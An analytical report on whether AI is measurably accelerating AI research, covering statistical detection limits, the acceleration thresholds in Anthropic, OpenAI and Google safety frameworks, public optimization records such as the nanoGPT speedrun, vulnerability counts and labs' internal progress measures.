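An analyst would miss a true change of exactly two standard errors about half the time, because scatter would push the estimate below the limit. For an 80% chance of detection, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With the illustrative inputs and a known old slope, that means 14-fold after one year or 5.2-fold after two.

The formula also assumes that each model is an independent piece of evidence. Developers often release several versions built on the same pre-trained model, and these tend to lie above or below the line together. If ten models carry only as much information as five independent ones, the limit rises by 41%. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives a possible example from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public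 ones, and dprkay took this as a sign that each pair shared a pre-trained model. The scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

A one-time jump in efficiency can look like a change in slope. Suppose efficiency steps up by 0.5 log-units at the start of a year and then continues to grow at its old rate. If the analyst forces the lines fitted before and after the jump to meet, then with one year of data the slope will appear to rise by about 0.75 log-units a year. This false rise shrinks to 0.38 after two years and keeps shrinking. Fitting a separate line to each period avoids the error, and the formula above assumes this method. But if no jump occurred, forcing the lines to meet would roughly halve the detection limit.

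dprkay's redrawn charts show how much this choice can matter. METR found that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay suspected that the arrival of the Mythos models, a larger family than the earlier Opus models, had caused a jump as well. Allowing for the jump brought the change of slope down to 1.63 times. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone does not explain the data.

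Finally, analysts often choose the date of the break after looking at the data. Someone who tries twenty dates and reports the most striking result will find "significant" changes in noise far more than 5% of the time. One remedy is to judge each curve by how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the early part of each series, from a straight line to ones that rise toward infinity, and compared their predictions for the following six months. It also tried filling in daily values between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. On the three measures that accelerated, several different curves predicted about equally well, so the data supported an acceleration much more strongly than any particular rate.

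### How noisy the public data are

Ten models a year is realistic for a series of record-setting models. In Epoch AI's list for the ECI, six models in a row set records among non-reasoning models between mid-May 2024 and early February 2025, a pace of about eight a year.

The scatter is harder to estimate. On the ECI, the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. If we use this as the scatter and assume 10 models a year, the detection limit after one year is 4.4 points a year. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so an analyst could notice an acceleration of at least 31%.

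That is far more sensitive than the efficiency example, in which only a doubling of the slope was visible after a year. The difference arises because a scatter of two ECI points equals less than two months of progress, whereas a scatter of 0.5 log-units on a threefold-a-year trend equals five and a half months. The true scatter on the ECI is probably larger than two points, because models also differ for reasons other than measurement error, such as how hard their developers tuned them for the benchmarks. An acceleration in the ECI may also come from extra training compute rather than efficiency.

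Epoch AI has detected an acceleration this way. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and Epoch AI dates this 90% acceleration to April 2024. With a scatter of 2 points and two years of data on each side, the smallest detectable acceleration would be roughly 30%, so one of 90% should be easy to see. The same method would probably miss the 10% or 15% acceleration that a good number of AI-discovered optimizations might produce.

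### The accelerations that companies have set as thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each list an acceleration of AI progress as a warning sign in their safety frameworks. Their definitions differ in how much acceleration counts and whether anyone could measure it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, sets no numerical threshold for acceleration. Its first acceleration level applies when a model has contributed to AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A separate automation level requires a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google may use information about its own progress to decide whether a model has reached either level. This makes sense because its internal data should be better than any public data, but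 outsiders cannot check the decision without a number or a named baseline. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches it either by being an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. If a model meets either condition, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

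If progress ran five times faster, a threefold yearly trend would become a 243-fold one (3⁵). With a scatter of 0.5 and 10 models a year, the change would still take almost five months to become visible. Only four models would have come out by then, so the formula is only a rough guide here. OpenAI could see the change sooner by testing unfinished models internally, but an outsider would probably learn of it only after the "several months" had passed.

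A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Suppose such an assistant doubles the productivity of research labor. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research would speed up by a factor of 1.41. With the same inputs, that speedup would take about 22 months to show up in the public trend, so a company could pass the threshold long before the effect was visible there.

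The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. The second criticism is hard to dispute because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, say how to compare one release with another or specify how many months count as "several". An analyst could use the gap between the ECI scores of o1 and o3 as the unit, but the framework does not specify this method.

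The essay instead proposes halting when AI models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This has a statistical advantage, because detecting a fixed level takes one good measurement, while detecting an acceleration takes enough models to estimate two slopes. The disadvantage is that task length measures what a model can do rather than how fast research is moving. A company's models could reach two-month tasks without its research having sped up at all, or its research could speed up a great deal before then.

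The wording may soon change. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in May, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has the lowest numerical threshold of the three companies. The latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy is 3.4, in force since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy has one threshold for automated research and two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. The baseline accounts for both the pace Anthropic would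 expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

An earlier version did not make clear what had to double. In April Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large because doubling productivity might speed up research only 1.41-fold, as in the example of OpenAI's research assistant.

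The threshold refers to capabilities, not efficiency. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capabilities improve through both better methods and more training compute. She estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast.

The published trends give a similar answer. Training compute grows about 1.61 log-units a year, and better methods, with an estimated sixfold gain, add 1.77, for a total of 3.38. If compute growth stayed the same, doubling the total would require methods to add 5.15 log-units a year, or 2.9 times the old rate. That would raise the yearly efficiency gain from 6-fold to about 170-fold. The extra 3.38 log-units a year equal 336 separate savings of 1%. With the illustrative inputs, a change of that size would show up in efficiency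 data after about six months if developers promptly published the training compute of their leading models, but most do not.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what a year of data can establish about capabilities themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The lower end is below the estimate by 0.4 times the earlier pace, while two standard errors in the illustrative example equal the whole of the earlier pace, so METR's data seem somewhat less noisy. Under METR's main analysis, the data are good enough to rule out an unchanged slope but not to determine whether the pace has doubled. METR's range across methods is wider, at 1.1 to 2.9.

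An even finer distinction came up in the review of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. No benchmark trend could settle this, because with a scatter of 0.5 and 10 models a year, telling 1.97 from 2 on a threefold trend would take about ten years of data.

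Trends are also slow to respond. In the illustrative example, a doubling of research speed takes one year to become visible, and if findings first need six months to reach a released model, it would go unconfirmed for 18 months. Zinner notes that Anthropic warned investors in October that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact, and said in November that this had already happened.

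To account for the delay, the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it either observes or expects. On November 10, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

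A few days before the announcement, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The company's decision is defensible because it takes a long time to confirm anything from a trend, but it relies on forecasts that outsiders can't examine instead of a measurement they could eventually repeat. Zinner points out that METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

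## Checking public records on fixed tasks

Most public efficiency data are too noisy to reveal a gain of a few percent. The main exception is fixed-target records, which are public series of the best results on one unchanging task, with the hardware held constant. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, every final run uses the same eight Nvidia H100 chips and is ranked only by time. Each entry has a date, public code and usually a named author, so an outsider can see when an improvement arrived and who submitted it.

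These records show even very small gains. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every speedrun record since January 2025, including one that cut the time from 169 to 168.7 seconds, or 0.2%. Contestants can establish a gain that small because each run takes only minutes, so they can average many runs.

Even here, measurement conditions sometimes change. When the organizers changed their timing method and updated PyTorch, one existing record's time rose from 176 to 180.8 seconds. That 2.7% rise is larger than most of the improvements on Brunborg's list, so an analyst has to exclude it from the trend.

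Because the contest measures time, it captures faster kernels as well as better training methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill estimates that the same hardware can now train a model of GPT-2's quality about 707 times as fast as in 2019. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold. As METR noted in April, the two nearly agree on the number of operations needed, which falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years that compounds to a 27- to 41-fold reduction, so in Whitfill's estimate a large part of the speedup comes from running operations faster.

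### METR's survey of seven records

In its August 2026 survey of discovery, METR looked for changes in the overall pace of each public series around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might become visible. AI agents collected and analyzed all the data. METR's staff checked the results but warned that mistakes probably remained, and called their conclusions "very loose observations".

Seven of the series track optimization, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of them.

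| Record | What counts as progress | Pace, as of August 2026 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Less time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Less time to train an image classifier | Latest acknowledged record cut the time by about 23% | That record, and a later disputed claim |
| Stockfish | Stronger play by a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One speed patch of 0.6% |
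| Gurobi | Faster solving of a fixed set of problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Better solutions to a public library of problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize | A smaller compressed copy of Wikipedia text | Last record in October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | A lower proved limit on the work needed | Down 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

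Three of the seven flat series could hardly have shown a change in 2026. Gurobi's data end with its 2025 release, and the Hutter Prize and the matrix multiplication exponent both go years without a new record. The exponent improved six times between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, there is a 75% chance of no improvement in any given eight months. If AI had doubled the rate in January, the chance of no improvement by the end of August would still have been 56%. METR's finding therefore depends mostly on nanoGPT, CIFAR-10, Stockfish and MIPLIB.

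### AI's share of the nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had submitted 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. METR read the code and description of each record and found four that the official history credits jointly to an AI agent and a human. Specialist teams had built all four agents for machine learning research. Brunborg's list gives the times.

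| Record | AI system | What it changed | Time before and after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between chips, and connections that skip layers | 159.4 → 157.5 s | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Combined several steps into one kernel | 106.9 → 105.9 s | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | How kernels read and write memory | 92.1 → 91.68 s | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Learning-rate schedule, and shorter texts early in training | 90.96 → 89.76 s | 1.3% |

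The four cuts add up to 0.039 log-units. From record 32 to record 77, the record improved by 0.616 log-units in total, so the cuts credited to AI agents make up about 6% of the progress and 9% of the records. Their average improvement was 1.0%, compared with 1.3% for all records in that stretch. If nobody else had found the same savings, the March record would have been about 89.5 seconds instead of 86.1. The agents' cuts lowered the record but were too small to noticeably change the trend.

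METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but said they looked much like recent human contributions. In one case, Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts lay behind these records, how much computing they took or how closely people directed the agents.

By August, METR counted five AI-attributed records and still considered their share of the progress fairly small. It could not tell whether the contest had accelerated. The record time barely changed from January to August 2025, and some observers thought the contest was over after an early 15-fold gain, according to *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Steady progress resumed in September. METR thinks unreported AI use could conceivably have contributed to this recovery. If so, the effect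 began several months before the January date METR had highlighted.

### The tenfold drop after METR's survey

Since August, the speedrun time has fallen from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, and on October 28 Brunborg reported 6.7 seconds. Together the two steps are a tenfold speedup, or 2.31 log-units, which is twice the 1.15 log-units that all contestants gained from January 2025 to August 2026. Before these two, no record since January 2025 had cut the time by more than about 8%.

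Earlier contestants had left the ordinary processors (CPUs) in the eight-H100 server almost idle. Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For a given sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints during training and learns how much weight to give them, so it benefits from text it had no time to train on. On some rarely repeated passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduce prediction error (loss) from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

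The 39.9-second record is harder to interpret because it combines at least six changes, including a new optimizer, less precise arithmetic and another large table of token sequences. Brunborg presents the hint method as his own, and readers can't tell from a record time who or what found the changes, or how much AI tools helped with either program.

METR's description of nanoGPT is therefore out of date, but its conclusion about AI may still hold. Two large improvements within a few months look more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. To establish a trend break, later records would have to keep arriving faster than before, now that the largest single saving has already been made.

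### The other records

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images, and contestants race to train a program on one A100 chip until it classifies 94% of the test images correctly. Hiverge's AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, to roughly 2 seconds. That is a gain of 0.26 log-units, more than six times the combined gain from the four nanoGPT records. A later claim of 1.828 seconds, which METR attributes to "Fulcrum/Fable", would cut the time by about another 8%. The contest's organizers had not acknowledged it by August, and METR notes concerns that the program may exploit the wording of the rules.

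CIFAR-10 is the best case for a visible AI contribution, since an AI system holds the record. But METR found that neither step was exceptionally large by the contest's historical standards, so the times alone would not show when AI took the record.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, probably provides the clearest evidence against a general acceleration. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same older version, on one machine with the same time limit. Results are measured in Elo points, and a 50-point lead means scoring about 57% against an opponent. For evenly matched programs, 20,000 games give a typical error of at most 2.5 points, so a normal year's gain of 50 points is easy to detect. METR saw no sign of acceleration. The one change credited to a language model, in July 2026, made the program 0.6% faster and did not set a record.

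Gurobi and MIPLIB both concern mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some choices must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Gurobi sells a program that solves these problems, and it tests each yearly release on the same problems and the same machine. Its four yearly speedups multiply to a factor of 1.4, or 0.08 log-units a year. That is much slower than the pace in an older review by Katja Grace, which found that some programs of this kind had roughly doubled in speed each year.

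MIPLIB is a public library of such problems, and its maintainers accept better solutions as people find them. METR counted hundreds of improvements over 28 releases and found no rise in the rate. This is a weaker test than Stockfish because the maintainers publish solutions in batches, submitters don't consistently report how they found them, and the hardware isn't held constant.

The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text. The score includes the size of the decompression program, and strict limits on memory and running time rule out graphics chips. A modern language model would be far too large and slow to serve as the compressor under these rules. An AI system could still write a better conventional compressor, but no entry credits AI with doing so.

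The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. If each matrix has $n$ rows and columns, the number of operations grows roughly as $n^\omega$. Strassen's 1969 method gave 2.807, and the best proved value by 2024 was 2.3713. Every step in the series is a human proof. The 48-multiplication method that AlphaEvolve found does not come close, because applying it repeatedly gives

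$$\log_4 48 \approx 2.79$$

That is slightly better than Strassen's method but worse than results mathematicians had proved by 1990. So an AI system can set a record for one size of matrix without changing the field's best-known record.

### The contrast with software vulnerabilities

METR found very different results in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and public databases give each known one an identifier and a date. The table compares the number of vulnerabilities reported in 2025 with the number reported in the first part of 2026.

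| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3× | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× | 1.3% |

Changes of this size are visible without statistics. The main US vulnerability database had also matched its 2025 total by early August. Mathematics is an intermediate case. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server doubled between January and July 2026, but METR found it hard to say how much the additional work was worth.

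The vulnerability counts exaggerate the practical change. The more severe categories grew less than the total, as did the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to the security company VulnCheck, known exploited flaws rose 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while reported flaws rose 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may narrow.

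The contrast also comes partly from what each series measures. Each new flaw adds one to a count, however minor, and researchers can search thousands of programs. A record changes only when someone beats the best result on a particular task. If AI systems found small savings in 10,000 companies' kernels, a count of optimizations would rise sharply while all seven records stayed flat.

### Testing the explanations

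METR offers four possible reasons why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery more than others.

Anthropic has pledged up to $100 million in AI credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Nobody has spent anything comparable on public optimization contests. In July, METR estimated that people had put about 1,650 hours into the nanoGPT speedrun by April 2026, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours, or $2,500.

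METR then tested how much progress agents would make with more spending. It gave AI agents 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 each to cover the chips and the model, and started them from the March 2026 record. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's estimate of human costs, Opus 4.8 matched people up to a budget of about $3,300 and then fell behind. That crossover point is very uncertain. It would be $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000.

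More money alone would therefore not have produced an acceleration with the models and tools used in that test. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. Cheaper experiments would have saved money but probably wouldn't have raised the final speedup much.

A larger effort did set records in a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, an AI startup, let two agents work on its idle chips for two weeks in the spring. The agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours and beat the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930, a 2% gain. By August, the best human claim was 2,600 steps.

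The agents in these experiments mostly tuned settings. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by changing a few numbers. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main changes that the two best agents made and would have accepted roughly 70% of them. But he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and of little help for other models. He rejected some as too fragile, such as one that stopped updating part of the model just short of the target. The change he liked best, a faster way of loading data, saved 0.4%.

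Noise adds to the difficulty because a 0.5% speedup may be luck, whereas a security researcher can often show that a flaw is real by making the program fail. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, reports 153 runs by 18 models on the step-counting contest, without internet access. All the models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or blamed it for failures caused by their own programming errors. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and later returned to ideas that had failed.

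This obstacle is shrinking quickly. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human claim of 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 had more time than most models, but it and Claude Opus 5 still led when the company compared all the models at equal budgets. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method or beat the human claim, so this improvement in skill would not have changed the public record.

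Secrecy could explain a flat nanoGPT record. People who find vulnerabilities usually report them so that someone can fix them, but an AI company has good reason to keep a better training method to itself. AI companies may also limit how much their models help public contestants. METR quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which describes measures that make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Secrecy is a poor explanation for a flat Stockfish record, though, because AI companies gain little by hiding improvements to a chess program.

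**Data quality.** METR suggests that a series looks flatter when discoveries are hard to track. That may apply to MIPLIB, but in general the flatter series have cleaner data. Stockfish and nanoGPT have some of the cleanest data in the survey. The vulnerability data are messier because companies publish flaws in batches and date them by disclosure.

Money, difficulty, and the difference between a count and a record together seem to explain the contrast best. Secrecy probably matters only for the series about training AI.

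### The puzzle of cheap discoveries

METR was surprised to find no acceleration in optimization. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried. They used a simple model and spent very little to run it. If anyone could do this, one would expect records to be broken everywhere.

The five problems were not a random sample. Researchers tend to pick problems with a quick automatic score, and the best result so far on some problems has had much less work behind it than the nanoGPT record. Five successes out of five also show only that the method could improve each result once, and it would have to keep improving them to change the slope of a trend.

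AI's contribution may not show up as a visible jump in these records. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares agents that stall until a better model arrives to pickers who have taken all the apples within reach. A cheap method could then find one improvement in each of five areas without changing the rate of progress in any of them. The paper still predicts that overall progress will look smooth, because new AI models arrive often, people's discoveries put more improvements within the agents' reach, and people also use AI in their own work. A smooth record is therefore compatible with a substantial contribution from AI.

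### What small public tasks can't capture

The nanoGPT speedrun trains a model with 124 million parameters. Leading models are about a thousand times as large or more, and only some ideas that work on the small model also work on them. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Brunborg's hints may be less useful at that size, since a large model trained for months can learn many of the same phrases directly. If so, we can infer little about the cost of training leading models from the biggest speedup in the contest's recent history. A 1% improvement could be worth millions of dollars if it works at every size.

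Agents' results on old versions of a contest can also mislead. When METR started agents from an early nanoGPT record, it found that they already knew later improvements from their training data. The only good evidence of discovery is a new public record, or a test whose starting point is too recent for the model to have seen the improvements that followed.

The five nanoGPT records credited to AI are a minimum for AI's contribution, because the credits omit any AI use that contestants did not report. At Microsoft, flaws were reported at 2.5 times the earlier rate, but only 1.3% of them carried any mark of AI. This suggests that public records might omit much of the AI use behind them, although people may also have searched harder without AI.

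Finally, a record can flatten because little remains to find. That is plausible for the matrix multiplication exponent, where six improvements in 14 years changed only the third decimal place. It was not yet true of nanoGPT, where METR found that a 1% gain took contestants about as much work when the record was 1.5 minutes as when it was 3 minutes. Contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Every person and agent in the contest had access to the server's idle CPUs, but none used them to achieve the sixfold speedup they made possible until October.

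## Reading the laboratories' own measures of progress

Public contests miss the methods that companies keep secret, which probably matter most for leading models. A company also knows how much compute each of its models used and can test the models long before release. In the fall of 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published internal measures of their progress.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

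Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a "Holistic Assessment of ML R&D Risks", which considers whether AI is speeding up machine learning research. It finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The two findings are compatible because "end-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a finished model. Agents can greatly speed up one stage while the other stages still delay the next model.

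Google's evidence includes its General Capability Index, an internal score for the overall ability of its models. The index has risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month, or 1.2 points a year. The units of such scales are arbitrary, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 14 points a year of Epoch AI's public index, the ECI. For example, the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises by about 0.57 units a year, and the ECI uses the same method with the numbers rescaled. Converting points into time is more useful. On Google's index, one point is ten months of progress at the usual pace, so a model 0.3 points above the trend line is three months ahead of the trend.

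Google's straight line is not surprising. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has also advanced linearly since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have advanced by 6 points a year. This agreement makes it less likely that Google's line is straight only because of the benchmarks Google chose, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures, since Gemini models set some of the ECI's records. Fitting a line only to the period since September 2024 also means comparing new models with a pace that had already risen.

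How much acceleration could Google have missed? Suppose that a typical model scores 0.2 points (two months of progress) above or below the line, and that Google has six models from the year after a suspected change. Two standard errors of the slope are then

$$2 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{12/6} = 0.57 \text{ points a year}$$

The pace of progress would have to rise by 47% before an analyst could distinguish the change from scatter. With three models over six months, it would have to roughly double. These inputs are illustrative, and a company that also scores its unreleased models can detect smaller changes. But a laboratory has far fewer models than the whole industry, so a finding of "no significant acceleration" is good evidence against a large change but poor evidence against one of 10% or 20%.

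Google's safety framework gives no numerical threshold for acceleration, so the company decides how much counts. It also does the measuring and has a reason to prefer finding little acceleration. The finding could still be true, but an outsider should rely more on the measurements than on the word "significant", which could mean either statistically detectable or large enough to matter.

### Why Argon scored above the line

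Gemini 4 Argon scored higher on the index than the trend predicted. Google attributed the difference to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Outside tests confirm that the jump was large. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives Argon 53 points on the firm's own index, 23 more than Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out more than seven months earlier. But almost half of that gain had happened before Argon came out, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, had already reached 41. A chart of large models alone would leave out this intermediate step and show seven months without progress followed by a sudden jump.

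Argon also only matched the frontier, tying with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that has fallen behind can exceed its own trend for a while by using methods that others have already shown to work.

Extra compute could easily put a model visibly above the line without any change in research speed. As a rough check, the numbers in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that each log-unit of training compute adds 0.168 units of capability, so doubling compute adds 0.116. When capability is rising by 0.57 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress, or 0.25 points on Google's index if the same relationship holds for Gemini. A model trained with five times the expected compute would be nearly six months ahead.

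"Organizational investment" is harder to interpret. It could mean moving more researchers onto Gemini, but it could also include paying for the chips that coding agents run on, so the explanation doesn't completely rule out help from AI.

Argon's test results also show that models with the same capability score can differ widely in efficiency. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score but used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Artificial Analysis calculated a cost of $1.99 per task for Argon and $3.26 for Astra, but Argon's figure includes a temporary 50% launch discount. At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra.

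### What the code figures imply

Google's second finding is easier to quantify, though secondary accounts differ slightly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) cites the safety report for the figure that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same rise but describes the changes only as having heavy AI input.

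The 75% is a share of code and the 91% is a share of changes, but the two figures are roughly consistent. If 91% of changes were each at least 75% AI-written, and all changes were about the same size, AI would have written at least 68% of the code.

People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes repeatedly, which leaves about 12% that needed little attention. Suppose those 12% used to take 12% of engineers' coding time and now take none. Coding would be 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as productive. If AI also halved the time people spend on the rest, coding would be 2.27 times as productive. Coding is only part of research, however. If it used to take 30% of research labor, then all research labor together becomes

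$$\frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.44} = 1.20$$

times as productive. With labor and experiment compute weighted equally and compute unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of 1.10. Google's index would then rise by 1.32 points a year instead of 1.20, which is far too small a difference to see with six models. So AI can write most of a laboratory's code and make its engineers much faster at coding, and the laboratory can still truthfully find no significant acceleration.

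Argon reached its first selected users on September 30, so most of the research behind it came before September, when the share of heavily AI-written changes reached 91%. If this shift toward AI-written changes speeds up research, the effect would appear in later models.

The safety report also gives some idea of how reliable AI is in Google's daily work. As he did for OpenAI, Naam compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with a figure derived from the company's internal data. The benchmarks give 26.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability, which is 177 times the roughly nine minutes he derives from Google's data. The gap shrinks to a factor of 41 when he matches the benchmark estimate to the models behind the internal data.

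Agents can still save work on longer tasks, but the comparison shows why a capability index is not a sound measure of how much research AI can do. The index is based on the finished model's benchmark results, while AI's contribution to research depends on messy tasks that benchmarks seldom include.

### Kavukcuoglu's statement in November

Google's message changed about a month after the safety report. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases.

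Some coverage went much further than the interview. Faisal notes that the article never quotes Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement". That phrase is the newspaper's summary, and the article gives no figure for how much AI helped. A fact-check of eight viral claims about the interview found that only three matched its text.

The safety report and the interview can both be right, because the report is about the pace of research compared with the past and the interview is about what caused recent gains. AI could be a major factor, responsible for a quarter of all progress, even if overall progress is no faster than before.

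The definition is also very broad. Faisal includes AI systems that help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug their successors. Developers have trained models on AI-generated text for years. Whatever this contributed in earlier years is already reflected in the slope of Google's trend line, so it would count toward Kavukcuoglu's claim without changing that slope.

Faster releases do not necessarily mean faster progress. Google released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, four variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, in the 36 days between October 13 and November 18. These releases add points to a chart of progress without making the trend steeper. Even shortening the time between finishing a model and releasing it has only a one-time effect. If Google used to wait six months and now waits three, the public sees three months of progress early,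 and the trend then continues at its old rate.

Timing could also account for some of the difference. The safety report assesses research up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking after three more releases. On Google DeepMind's podcast on November 19, he said that AI agents already control some of the computing resources for developing the next generations of Gemini and use them to run experiments. Because those experiments are for future models, they can't explain the quality of the current Gemini. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he considered the laboratory still far from a complete self-improvement loop without human intervention.

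In October, Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to compute and organizational investment. If the "recent gains" in the interview include Argon's, the company has given two different explanations of the same improvement within two months. The explanations are compatible only if some of the extra compute and investment went to AI agents. That is quite possible, but Google has not said so.

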